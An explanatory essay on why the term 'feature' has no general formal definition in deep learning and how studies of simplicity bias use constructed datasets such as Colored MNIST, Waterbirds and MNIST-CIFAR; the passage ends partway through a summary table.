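# Why "feature" has no general formal definition, and why studies of simplicity bias use constructed datasets

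## What do studies of simplicity bias claim, and where does the word "feature" come in?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest properties of their input that solve a task, even when more complex properties would solve it as well. Researchers call such properties features. The tendency matters because a network that relies on a single simple feature can do well on every ordinary test and then fail once that feature no longer predicts the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from datasets that researchers built around features they chose, because nobody has a definition of "feature" that picks out the features of an ordinary photograph.

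### Classifiers and how they learn

Most experiments on simplicity bias use classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. With two classes, one score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class. The points where the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which divides the space of inputs between the two classes. The distance from the boundary to the nearest data point is the margin. If the margin is small, changing some inputs slightly is enough to change their predicted class.

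Between the input and the scores lie one or more hidden layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest such function is the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of all the units in a layer, for one input, make up that layer's activation vector. For a network with a single hidden layer of m units, the whole computation fits on one line:

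f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here x is the input, and w, b and a are the adjustable numbers. Each ReLU adds one bend. The decision boundary would always be flat, or linear, without these bends, but enough of them let it bend around almost any arrangement of data.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For a small batch of labelled examples, the algorithm computes how far the scores are from the labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The labels are the only guidance, and the label "swan" doesn't identify which property of a photograph makes it a swan. Two image collections recur in this literature. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes,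 such as automobiles and trucks.

Theorists also ask how much a network changes internally while it trains. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which scores the similarity of two inputs by multiplying the gradients of the network's output at each. The score measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move, the kernel stays fixed, and the network classifies a new input by its fixed similarity to the training examples. In the rich regime, the hidden activations change substantially and adapt to the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a multiplier on the output determines the regime. With the multiplier at 0.1, the weights of a 200-unit network grew and clustered around the directions that mattered for the task. At 30,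 the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Practical networks often operate far from the lazy extreme, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026).

### Ordinary tests and shortcuts

To test a classifier, researchers usually split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, so any regularity that holds by accident in the training part also holds in the test part. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives later differ systematically from those it was trained on.

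In a small example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell images of stars from images of moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, moons in the top left or bottom right, and moons were smaller than stars. At least three rules therefore solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. Testing on similar images cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers placed the objects elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use location.

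Geirhos and his co-authors call a rule of this kind a shortcut, because it passes ordinary tests but fails under altered conditions. Their examples from practice include classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach. Another is a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

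Simple and unreliable are different properties of a feature, although researchers sometimes treat "simplicity bias" and "shortcut learning" as synonyms. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), which proposes suppressing simple features during training, concedes that on some datasets a simple feature may be the best one available. Unreliable features can also be complex. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that in such cases a preference for simplicity protects the network by delaying its use of the complex feature.

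### Swans and bears

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of telling swans from bears, with photographs in which the background, the animal's colour and the animal's shape each suffice to separate the two classes. A classifier that used all three would be more robust, because if one changed, the other two would still indicate the correct class. A classifier with an extreme simplicity bias uses only one, such as colour, and its output stays the same whatever happens to the other two.

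*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the task is to tell white swans from bears. A nearly linear classifier that uses only colour gets most photographs right but fails on polar bears. A classifier that infers shape could be right almost every time, though it needs a more complicated boundary. The simple feature therefore predicts the label less well than the complex one, and a network that relies only on colour loses some accuracy even without distribution shift.

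Arpit and colleagues (2017), Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) and Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) used simplicity bias to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still do well on new data. Shah and colleagues later used it to explain why small disturbances and shifts in the data degrade their performance so badly.

The earlier explanation was that, of all the functions that fit the training data, SGD tends to find one of the simpler ones. That claim needs only a measure of complexity for whole functions. To explain brittleness, researchers have to name what the network left unused, and this is where the word "feature" comes in. To say that a network missed the shape of the swan, they have to treat shape as separate from colour and background.

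### What the claim presupposes

The strong form of the simplicity bias claim is that networks rely on the simplest feature and ignore the others. To test it, an experimenter needs a list of the features, a ranking of them by simplicity, a measure of how well each predicts the label, and a measure of how much the trained network relies on each.

In older kinds of machine learning, the list of features came with the data. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives a table that relates weather to students' test scores, with temperature, humidity and pressure as the features. Every column has a name and a meaning. In an image, the columns are pixels, and no single pixel represents the shape of a swan. People choose to describe the image by shape, colour and background, but they could also describe it by the length of the neck, the share of blue in the frame or the sharpness of the outline. A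 claim that the network ignores "the others" depends on which of these descriptions count as separate features.

A ranking of features by simplicity has to be based on something other than the network's own behaviour. In the feature-sieve proposal, simple features are quickly learned "by definition". This may do no harm when the goal is to find and suppress such features, but it would make the claim that networks learn simple features first true by definition. To avoid this circularity, Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature alone. Others have proposed different measures, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus among them.

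Even the result on the toy images of stars and moons is hard to explain by counting straight pieces. Comparing the sum of all the pixel values with a threshold implements the white-pixel rule. Adding the values in two quadrants and subtracting those in the other two implements the location rule. Both rules are linear in the pixels, so they are equally simple by this count, yet the network learned the location rule.

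Predictive power matters because a network that ignores an uninformative property shows no bias. If swans and bears were equally likely to stand in sunshine, nobody would expect a classifier to respond to sunshine. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, Paren defines the predictivity of a feature as the fraction of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. In the polar-bear version of the task, colour would score below 1 and shape close to 1. If colour were the better predictor, a preference for it could be explained without appealing to simplicity.

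Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show which features a trained network relies on. When colour, shape and background all indicate the same label, a network that uses any one of them gives the same answers as a network that uses all three, so the experimenter has to vary them separately. Shah and colleagues adopt a measure called randomised accuracy. They replace one part of each input with the same part of another, randomly drawn input, leave the rest and the label unchanged, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls to 50 per cent on two equally common classes, the network was getting nothing usable from the parts that stayed in place. If accuracy does not change, the network did not need the part that was replaced. They also compare the logits before and after the replacement, because a feature can change the scores without changing any answer.

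Saying that a network ignores one feature is also a stronger claim than saying it relies on another. A network that relies mostly on colour may still respond somewhat to shape. It may also rely on different features at different stages of training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) followed a network as it trained on coloured digits. The network relied mainly on colour early in training and on the identity of the digit later. Evidence that networks learn a simple feature first is therefore not evidence that they ignore the others at the end of training.

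### The complaint of Morwani and colleagues

The list of features is the most important of the four requirements, because an experimenter can rank features, measure their predictive power and swap them only after deciding what they are. Morwani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "the notion of feature itself is vague and lacks a rigorous definition". They add that earlier studies avoided this problem by using carefully designed datasets in which certain features were present by construction and their simplicity was easy to judge. In their view, the observations therefore hold only for those datasets, and nobody has a general method for detecting simplicity bias in a given model on a given dataset.

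The complaint is partly self-criticism, because two of the four researchers who made it, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli, had also co-written one of the studies it names, by Shah and colleagues. In that 2020 study, Shah and colleagues said that the notion of *simplicity* was vague, and they made it precise for datasets whose features they had chosen. They presented the extension to other datasets as a conjecture. By 2023 the concern was about the features themselves, and Morwani and colleagues addressed it with a definition that replaces the list of features with a small subspace of the input. The general question is still open. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues listed the formal definition of learned features among ten open directions for deep-learning theory, separately from the question of which kind of complexity networks minimise.

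How serious the complaint is for a particular experiment depends on where its data came from. In a synthetic dataset, a formula generates every number. Shah and colleagues, for example, draw one coordinate uniformly between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. That coordinate is a feature because they defined it as one, and a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The list of features is complete because whoever wrote the formula knows everything in the data.

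A semi-synthetic dataset combines or alters real data. Coloured versions of MNIST are the simplest kind: the experimenter colours handwritten digits red or green and decides how often the colour agrees with the label. Another dataset joins an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image. The experimenter controls the built-in features and can swap one without changing the other, but the real images also have properties that the experimenter did not specify. For example, a handwritten zero usually has an empty centre and a one usually does not, so a network described as using the digit to separate zeros from ones may be using a few pixels in the middle.

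Natural datasets come with labels but no list of features. One example is Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. To show simplicity bias in such data, researchers must either write a list of features by hand and defend it, or state the claim in a way that doesn't need one.

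## Why is there no general definition of a feature?

A "feature" here is a property of the input that could be used for prediction, such as the colour of a swan, not a part of the network. A general definition would identify the features of any dataset, including ordinary photographs. Researchers have proposed such definitions, but five obstacles have kept any of them from working for all datasets.

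### If every function is a feature, so is the correct label

The most permissive definition in common use comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference although the classifier changes its answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that assigns a real number to every input. How "furry" an image looks would be one such function. They shift and scale each function so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels y of +1 or −1, they then sort features by two conditions:

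- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over all permitted small alterations δ of the input.

E is the average over the data. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition even at γ = 0, because small alterations can cancel or reverse its agreement with the label.

The definition served its purpose. The researchers altered images imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, then labelled each image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still did well on unaltered test images, so the imperceptible patterns must have carried information about the classes.

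However, the set of all functions is too large to be a useful list of features for studying simplicity bias. Suppose that two classes, labelled −1 and +1, are equally common and that every input has one correct label, y(x). The function f(x) = y(x) has mean 0 and variance 1, so it is a feature, and its usefulness is E[y·y] = 1. No feature can score higher, because a correlation never exceeds 1. The correct label is therefore the most useful feature, and every perfect classifier relies on it. A network's own score, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is also a feature. Every network then relies on exactly one feature, its own output, so saying that a network relies on a single feature doesn't distinguish it from any other network.

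The list of features is also infinite. Suppose g measures colour and h measures shape, the two are uncorrelated, and each has a usefulness of 0.6. For any angle θ, the blend cos θ·g + sin θ·h has mean 0 and variance 1, so it is also a feature. At 45 degrees its usefulness is (0.6 + 0.6)/√2, or about 0.85, so it is more useful than either colour or shape. A network that uses only colour uses part of nearly every blend, so there is no definite number of features that it ignores.

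Ilyas and colleagues also noticed that their definition allows a useful non-robust feature to be made by adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one. The sum still correlates with the label, but a small change to the input can reverse its sign. They argued that their experiments rule out such constructions, because networks trained on them would not have done well on the original test images. By their own account, the experiments support a narrower notion of feature than their definition states, and they left formalizing that notion to future work.

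Later researchers kept the framework but narrowed it or questioned how widely it applies. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) counts only the outputs of neurons just before the final layer as features, which makes the list of features finite but dependent on the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses the 2019 definitions, but adds that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights rather than any feature of the data.

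Research on formal explanations, by contrast, treats the input variables themselves as the features. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, numbers them from 1 to m. This works for tables, but in a photograph it makes each pixel a feature.

### Perfect classifiers agree on every input that can occur

The support of a data distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, collected or not. If one classifier uses only colour, another uses only shape, and both are correct on every input in the support, then they give the same label to all of those inputs. More data from the same distribution therefore cannot distinguish them. Only an input outside the support can, such as a white bear when the distribution contains only brown bears.

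Two networks that give the same labels may still give different scores. Let c be a colour score and s a shape score, both positive for every swan and negative for every bear. Suppose two swans both have c = 0.5, but one has s = 0.2 and the other has s = 0.9. A network that outputs c gives both swans 0.5, while a network that outputs c + s gives them 0.7 and 1.4. An experimenter who can read the scores can therefore detect the use of shape without testing inputs outside the support.

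This works only if colour and shape vary separately within a class. If c = s = 1 for every swan and c = s = −1 for every bear, then c, s and their average are equal on every input in the support, so measuring a network's outputs on those inputs can't show which of the three it computes. All three also have the same usefulness, because usefulness is defined as an average over inputs that occur.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training pipelines that can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) traces the problem to the training objective, which measures error only on data from the training distribution and so leaves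 performance on other distributions undetermined. It proposes to measure how much is left undetermined by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on other distributions.

Methods that analyse a network's internals have the same limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss one such technique in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). It provably recovers concepts from pairs of examples in which those concepts change. But if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, it recovers quantities that match neither one separately.

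An experimenter can learn more by building inputs that the distribution never produces, such as a brown swan. But to build one, the experimenter must first decide that colour and shape are separate features, so this test cannot be used to identify the features.

### A change of coordinates can reverse the order of simplicity

The ranking of features by simplicity also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (u, v), both between 0 and 4. In the positive class, u is between 2 and 4, and v is between 1 and 3. In the negative class, u is between 0 and 2, and v is either between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4. Within each class, u and v are independent and uniformly distributed over these ranges. A single threshold at u = 2 separates the classes, but separating them by v takes two thresholds, at 1 and 3, because the negative class lies on both sides of the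 positive class.

We can now rewrite both numbers by swapping the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4. We add 2 to any value in the first interval and subtract 2 from any value in the second. Applying the same swap again restores the original values, so no information is lost.

| | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label by u, original | − | − | + | + |
| Label by v, original | − | + | + | − |
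| Label by u, rewritten | − | + | + | − |
| Label by v, rewritten | − | − | + | + |

Rewritten u follows exactly the distribution that v had, and rewritten v follows the one that u had. Nothing in either dataset shows which one is the original. A network with an extreme simplicity bias relies on u if trained on the original numbers and on v if trained on the rewritten ones. Someone who describes either network in the other coordinates will report that it relies on the more complex feature.

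With a second coordinate, a smooth map can achieve much the same, even though a continuous one-to-one map of a line cannot reorder intervals. This matters because one might object that no sensible measuring device would separate neighbouring values, as the previous map does. Suppose that |v| is at most 0.9 in the positive class and between 1.1 and 2 in the negative class, and let w be an uninformative number between −0.1 and 0.1. The map from (v, w) to (v, w + v²) is smooth, and it is one-to-one because subtracting v² undoes it. The new second coordinate is at most 0.91 for positive examples and at least 1.11 for negative ones, so one threshold on it separates the classes, where v needed two.

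Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing the coordinates, or blocks of coordinates, on which they count linear pieces. Applying the count to a photograph requires first recovering the right coordinates from the pixels.

Statisticians have studied this recovery problem as independent component analysis (ICA). They assume that an unknown invertible function f mixed statistically independent sources z into the observations x = f(z), and they try to recover z from x. Mild assumptions are enough to do this if f is linear. If f may be nonlinear, infinitely many solutions have independent components, a result that *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999).

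Independence is too weak a criterion for choosing features. Suppose we replace each observation's first coordinate with its percentile rank in the data, its second with its percentile rank among observations that share the same first coordinate, and so on. For continuous data, the new coordinates are always independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but starting with a different coordinate generally produces a different set. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that a construction of this kind produces independent components even when the true sources were not independent.

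Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if a change in one underlying factor, such as the position of an object, changes only one of its entries. They showed that if the joint density of d > 1 factors z₁, …, z_d is the product of their separate densities, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

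The easiest case has two independent, normally distributed factors, such as size and brightness, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantities (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. Any process that generates images from size and brightness can therefore be rewritten to generate the same images, with the same frequencies, from these two mixtures. A learner given only the images cannot determine which pair generated them. If its representation separates size from brightness, it mixes the other pair, and vice versa. The theorem extends this to distributions without the rotational symmetry of the normal, such as the uniform.

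The theorem covers only independent factors, although its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. It applies to learners that see observations without labels, and it holds for arbitrary generating processes. Real processes may have structure that a learner with suitable built-in preferences could exploit, so disentanglement may still work in practice. But the theorem shows that these preferences must come from somewhere other than the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with unlimited data, so a larger dataset cannot replace them.

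In experiments, the built-in preferences of existing methods were not enough to recover the true factors reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets with known factors. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

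Classification datasets also include labels, which the theorem does not take into account. But the interval example shows that labels alone don't solve the problem, because the rewriting leaves every label unchanged. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the mixing process, the sources can be recovered except for their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. If each transformation is continuous along the whole line, it cannot reorder intervals, so a count of thresholds would have a definite value. However, it is not possible to tell from photographs of swans alone whether they satisfy such conditions.

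### Simplicity depends on the language of description

Even with an agreed list of features, ranking them by simplicity would require a language for describing them, and a feature with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

For example, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They tried to read the state of the board from the network's hidden activations using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on those activations. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), probes trained to distinguish white stones from black were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

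Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between a stone's colour and its ownership. Let c be +1 for a white stone and −1 for a black one, and let t be +1 when white is to move and −1 when black is. The stone belongs to the current player exactly when m = c·t is +1. In a language whose basic terms are c and t, colour is a single term and ownership is a product of two. But c = m·t is also true, so in a language whose basic terms are m and t, ownership is the single term and colour is the product. A person looking at the board would probably call colour simpler, but ownership was easier to read with the probes.

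Measures based on description length reduce this dependence but do not remove it. Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so an object's shortest descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of the longer translator. This constant hardly matters for objects with very long descriptions, but the features in simplicity-bias experiments, such as a digit's colour or position, have short ones, and the constant can easily exceed the difference in length between them.

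A researcher could use the network's architecture as the language and call a feature simple if a small network of that type can compute it. The resulting ranking of features by simplicity would hold only for that type of network.

### Concepts people have, and features networks learn

The remaining obstacle is settling who or what decides which functions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how networks store information, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory definition of a feature and considered three working definitions.

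One proposed definition, used by Ilyas and colleagues, is that a feature is any function of the input. Elhage and his co-authors object that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of them, yet this definition counts all four as features. The features they observed also appeared reliably in different networks, which one would not expect of arbitrary functions.

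Another definition is that a feature is a property people can understand. This excludes the mixtures, but it also excludes any property people do not yet understand. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relied on a chemical structure unknown to chemists, that structure would not count as a feature. This omission would be serious in studies of simplicity bias, because experimenters might report that colour is the only feature a network uses when it also relies on a pattern they have no word for. The imperceptible patterns in the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues are of this kind.

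The last definition is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves are a feature, for example, because curve detectors occur repeatedly in capable vision networks. The definition allows for features that people don't understand and rules out arbitrary mixtures. Elhage and colleagues had it in mind throughout their study, although they called it "slightly circular".

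How much the circularity matters depends on the claim. If features are defined as what a given network has learned, that network cannot ignore a feature, so simplicity bias is impossible by definition. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) comes close to this definition by assuming that features are what models use to make predictions. The large-network definition is less circular because it refers to a different network from the one under study, so a small network could ignore a feature that a larger one would represent. But if larger networks share the bias and also ignore a property, that property doesn't count as a feature, and the definition excludes the cases researchers are looking for.

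A definition based on what networks *can* learn is safer than one based on what they do learn, because it leaves room for simplicity bias. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) admits only those ways of dividing inputs into groups that can be learned from samples. In its toy example, trucks, ships, cats and dogs have just two labels, "object" and "animal", but the division into four groups is admissible because a learner could learn it if trained to. A network trained on the two labels could still ignore the difference between cats and dogs. The drawback of this approach is that the list of features changes with the learner and the number of samples. For example, dividing dogs by age may require a more powerful classifier or more data.

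Elhage and his co-authors did not commit to a definition of "feature" because they thought it important not to settle on one too early. They cited a book by Imre Lakatos on how often research forces people to rethink their definitions. Lakatos was a philosopher of mathematics, best known for a dialogue in which a class keeps revising its definition of a polyhedron as new counterexamples turn up.

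### How researchers use the word in 2026

By 2025, researchers still had not agreed on what "feature" means. Much of the disagreement is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues noted in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) that the field had no theoretical framework that formally defines features and predicts when they emerge.

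Publications from 2026 use "feature" for different parts of the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in a network's activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a representation a feature and treat what it means as an empirical question. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Lee and colleagues define a feature as any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

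*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these surveys, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal role in its expression. It does not commit to a mathematical form for that structure, and it allows for concepts that have no natural description in human terms. However, the same section says that it uses "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, so the survey is inconsistent about whether features must be intelligible to people.

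Separating two uses of "feature" clears up some of the confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for a part of the network and for the property of the input that this part represents. Philosophers call the part the vehicle of the representation and the property its content. A neuron that responds to curves is a vehicle, and the curve is its content. Claims about simplicity bias concern contents, since a network that ignores shape may have no vehicle for it.

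Other disagreements remain even with this distinction. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" in language models looked at pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. They also warn that no counterexample can refute a vague claim about "some features", because its defenders can always reply that they did not mean that feature.

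Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should wait for a single correct definition of a feature. Sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer sets of features depending on settings that the experimenter chooses, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues object that this search assumes, without examination, that a true set exists. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also says that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) similarly holds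 that what counts as a feature depends strongly on context. It uses parts of the input as its features, but notes that its theory would also work with more abstract ones.

Several working definitions are probably enough to explain how a particular network does a particular task. In studies of simplicity bias, however, two researchers with different lists of features can reach opposite conclusions about the same network even if they agree on everything it does, as in the example of the rearranged intervals. As a remedy for claims about linear representations, Lee and colleagues propose naming the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset before testing. A claim of simplicity bias made in the same way would hold only for the listed features, but an experiment could disprove it.

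## How do constructed datasets get around the missing definition?

A constructed dataset comes from a program, and whoever writes the program also writes the list of features. In the simplest case, the program takes a value a for one feature, a value b for another and some random detail ε, and turns them into an input:

x = G(a, b, ε)

If a program generates each image from a colour, a, and a digit, b, then colour and digit are the features. The makers can store a and b with every image, so nobody has to recover them from the pixels. The claim that a network uses colour and ignores the digit then means precisely that its output changes with a and stays the same when only b changes.

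Locatello and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from images alone whether they were generated from two independent factors, such as size and brightness, or from two mixtures of those factors. But the person who wrote the generator G knows which. In their synthetic datasets, Shah and colleagues multiply every input by a random rotation matrix, so each number the network receives is a mixture of features. Because they know the matrix, they can undo the rotation and change one feature at a time.

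The dataset's designers still choose which features to list. Colour plus digit is also a function of the image, and it is missing from the list only because they didn't include it. Experiments on constructed data test whether networks rely on some of the listed features more than others, and their conclusions hold relative to that list.

### Features that predict the label

The most direct method is to build each input from separate blocks, one for each feature. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, one half of each image is a digit and the other half is a photograph.

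Another method is to overlay an attribute on existing images. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST this way to test a training method that is meant to ignore unreliable correlations. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
2. Flip the provisional label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
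3. Copy the final label and flip the copy with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in another and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test set. Because the makers chose these numbers, we can work out the best rule for the training data before training a network. When colour and digit disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the best rule always follows colour. If the two training sets are the same size, this rule scores 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4 and 17.1 per cent. The extra training accuracy probably comes from memorising individual images, and the test result means that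 the network did not follow colour for every image.

This result is weak evidence of simplicity bias, because colour is also the better predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that any method that only minimises the training error will tend to use colour. One way to separate the two explanations is to swap the features' roles. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) built a flipped version in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the unreliable one. Both versions are the same abstract problem about two noisy bits, so a difference in results has to come from how the network processes colours and digits.

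Researchers can also build a dataset by combining parts of different photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds, a dataset for studying reliance on backgrounds, by pasting birds cut from existing photographs onto scenes of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The researchers could balance the test set only because they controlled how the images were made. They also used a collection of celebrity faces, but had no way to produce more images of blond men, the rarest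 group.

ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 97.3 per cent of the Waterbirds test images correctly when each combination of bird and background was weighted by how common it was in training, but only 60.0 per cent for the worst combination. The background clearly affected its classifications, but the network also used the birds, because a network that used only the background would have got almost every mismatched image wrong.

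### Features in conflict and in competition

An experimenter can also leave the training data alone and build only the test images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects by texture or by shape. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, in 16 categories. They combined these into 1,280 images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a network that answers "cat" is counted as using shape, while one that answers "elephant" is counted as using texture. The measure of bias leaves out answers that match neither.

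The researchers had to define their terms, so they took texture to mean an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and shape to mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. They also kept only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Otherwise a network might have classified an image by its texture only because it could not recognise the object.

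All four networks chose texture more often than shape. However, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) observes that nobody had controlled how well texture and shape predict the categories in ImageNet. The networks may have preferred texture because it was the better predictor.

Researchers can study training without labels by adding competing content to pictures. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture and to distinguish them from copies of other pictures. A feature is useful for this task if both copies share it and other pictures differ in it, whether or not it predicts any label. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added an MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph at nine fixed places and varied the number of distinct digits in the training set. The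 more distinct digits there are, the more a digit helps to identify its picture.

As the number of digits rose, a linear classifier trained on the network's activations became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Networks trained with ImageNet labels were hardly affected, as expected, since the digits were unrelated to the labels. Chen and colleagues found it difficult to say how much information a digit carries, so they also built a dataset with extra image channels that hold a known number of random bits. A few of these bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning useful features of the picture.

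Constructed datasets also let researchers make one feature more prominent without changing what it is. In one study, researchers put two digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second from 20 to 80 pixels a side. In one setting, the accuracy of networks trained without labels on the small digit fell from 98.7 to about 20 per cent, close to that of an untrained network. Networks trained with labels stayed at 99 per cent or more on both digits.

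### How the makers know which feature is simpler

The strong claim of simplicity bias presupposes a list of features, a ranking of them by simplicity, and measures of how predictive each one is and how much a model relies on it. The five datasets provide these to different degrees.

| Dataset | Listed features | Predictive power in training | Basis of the simplicity ranking | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
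| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit; photograph | Both complete | Analogy with synthetic data | Swap one block |
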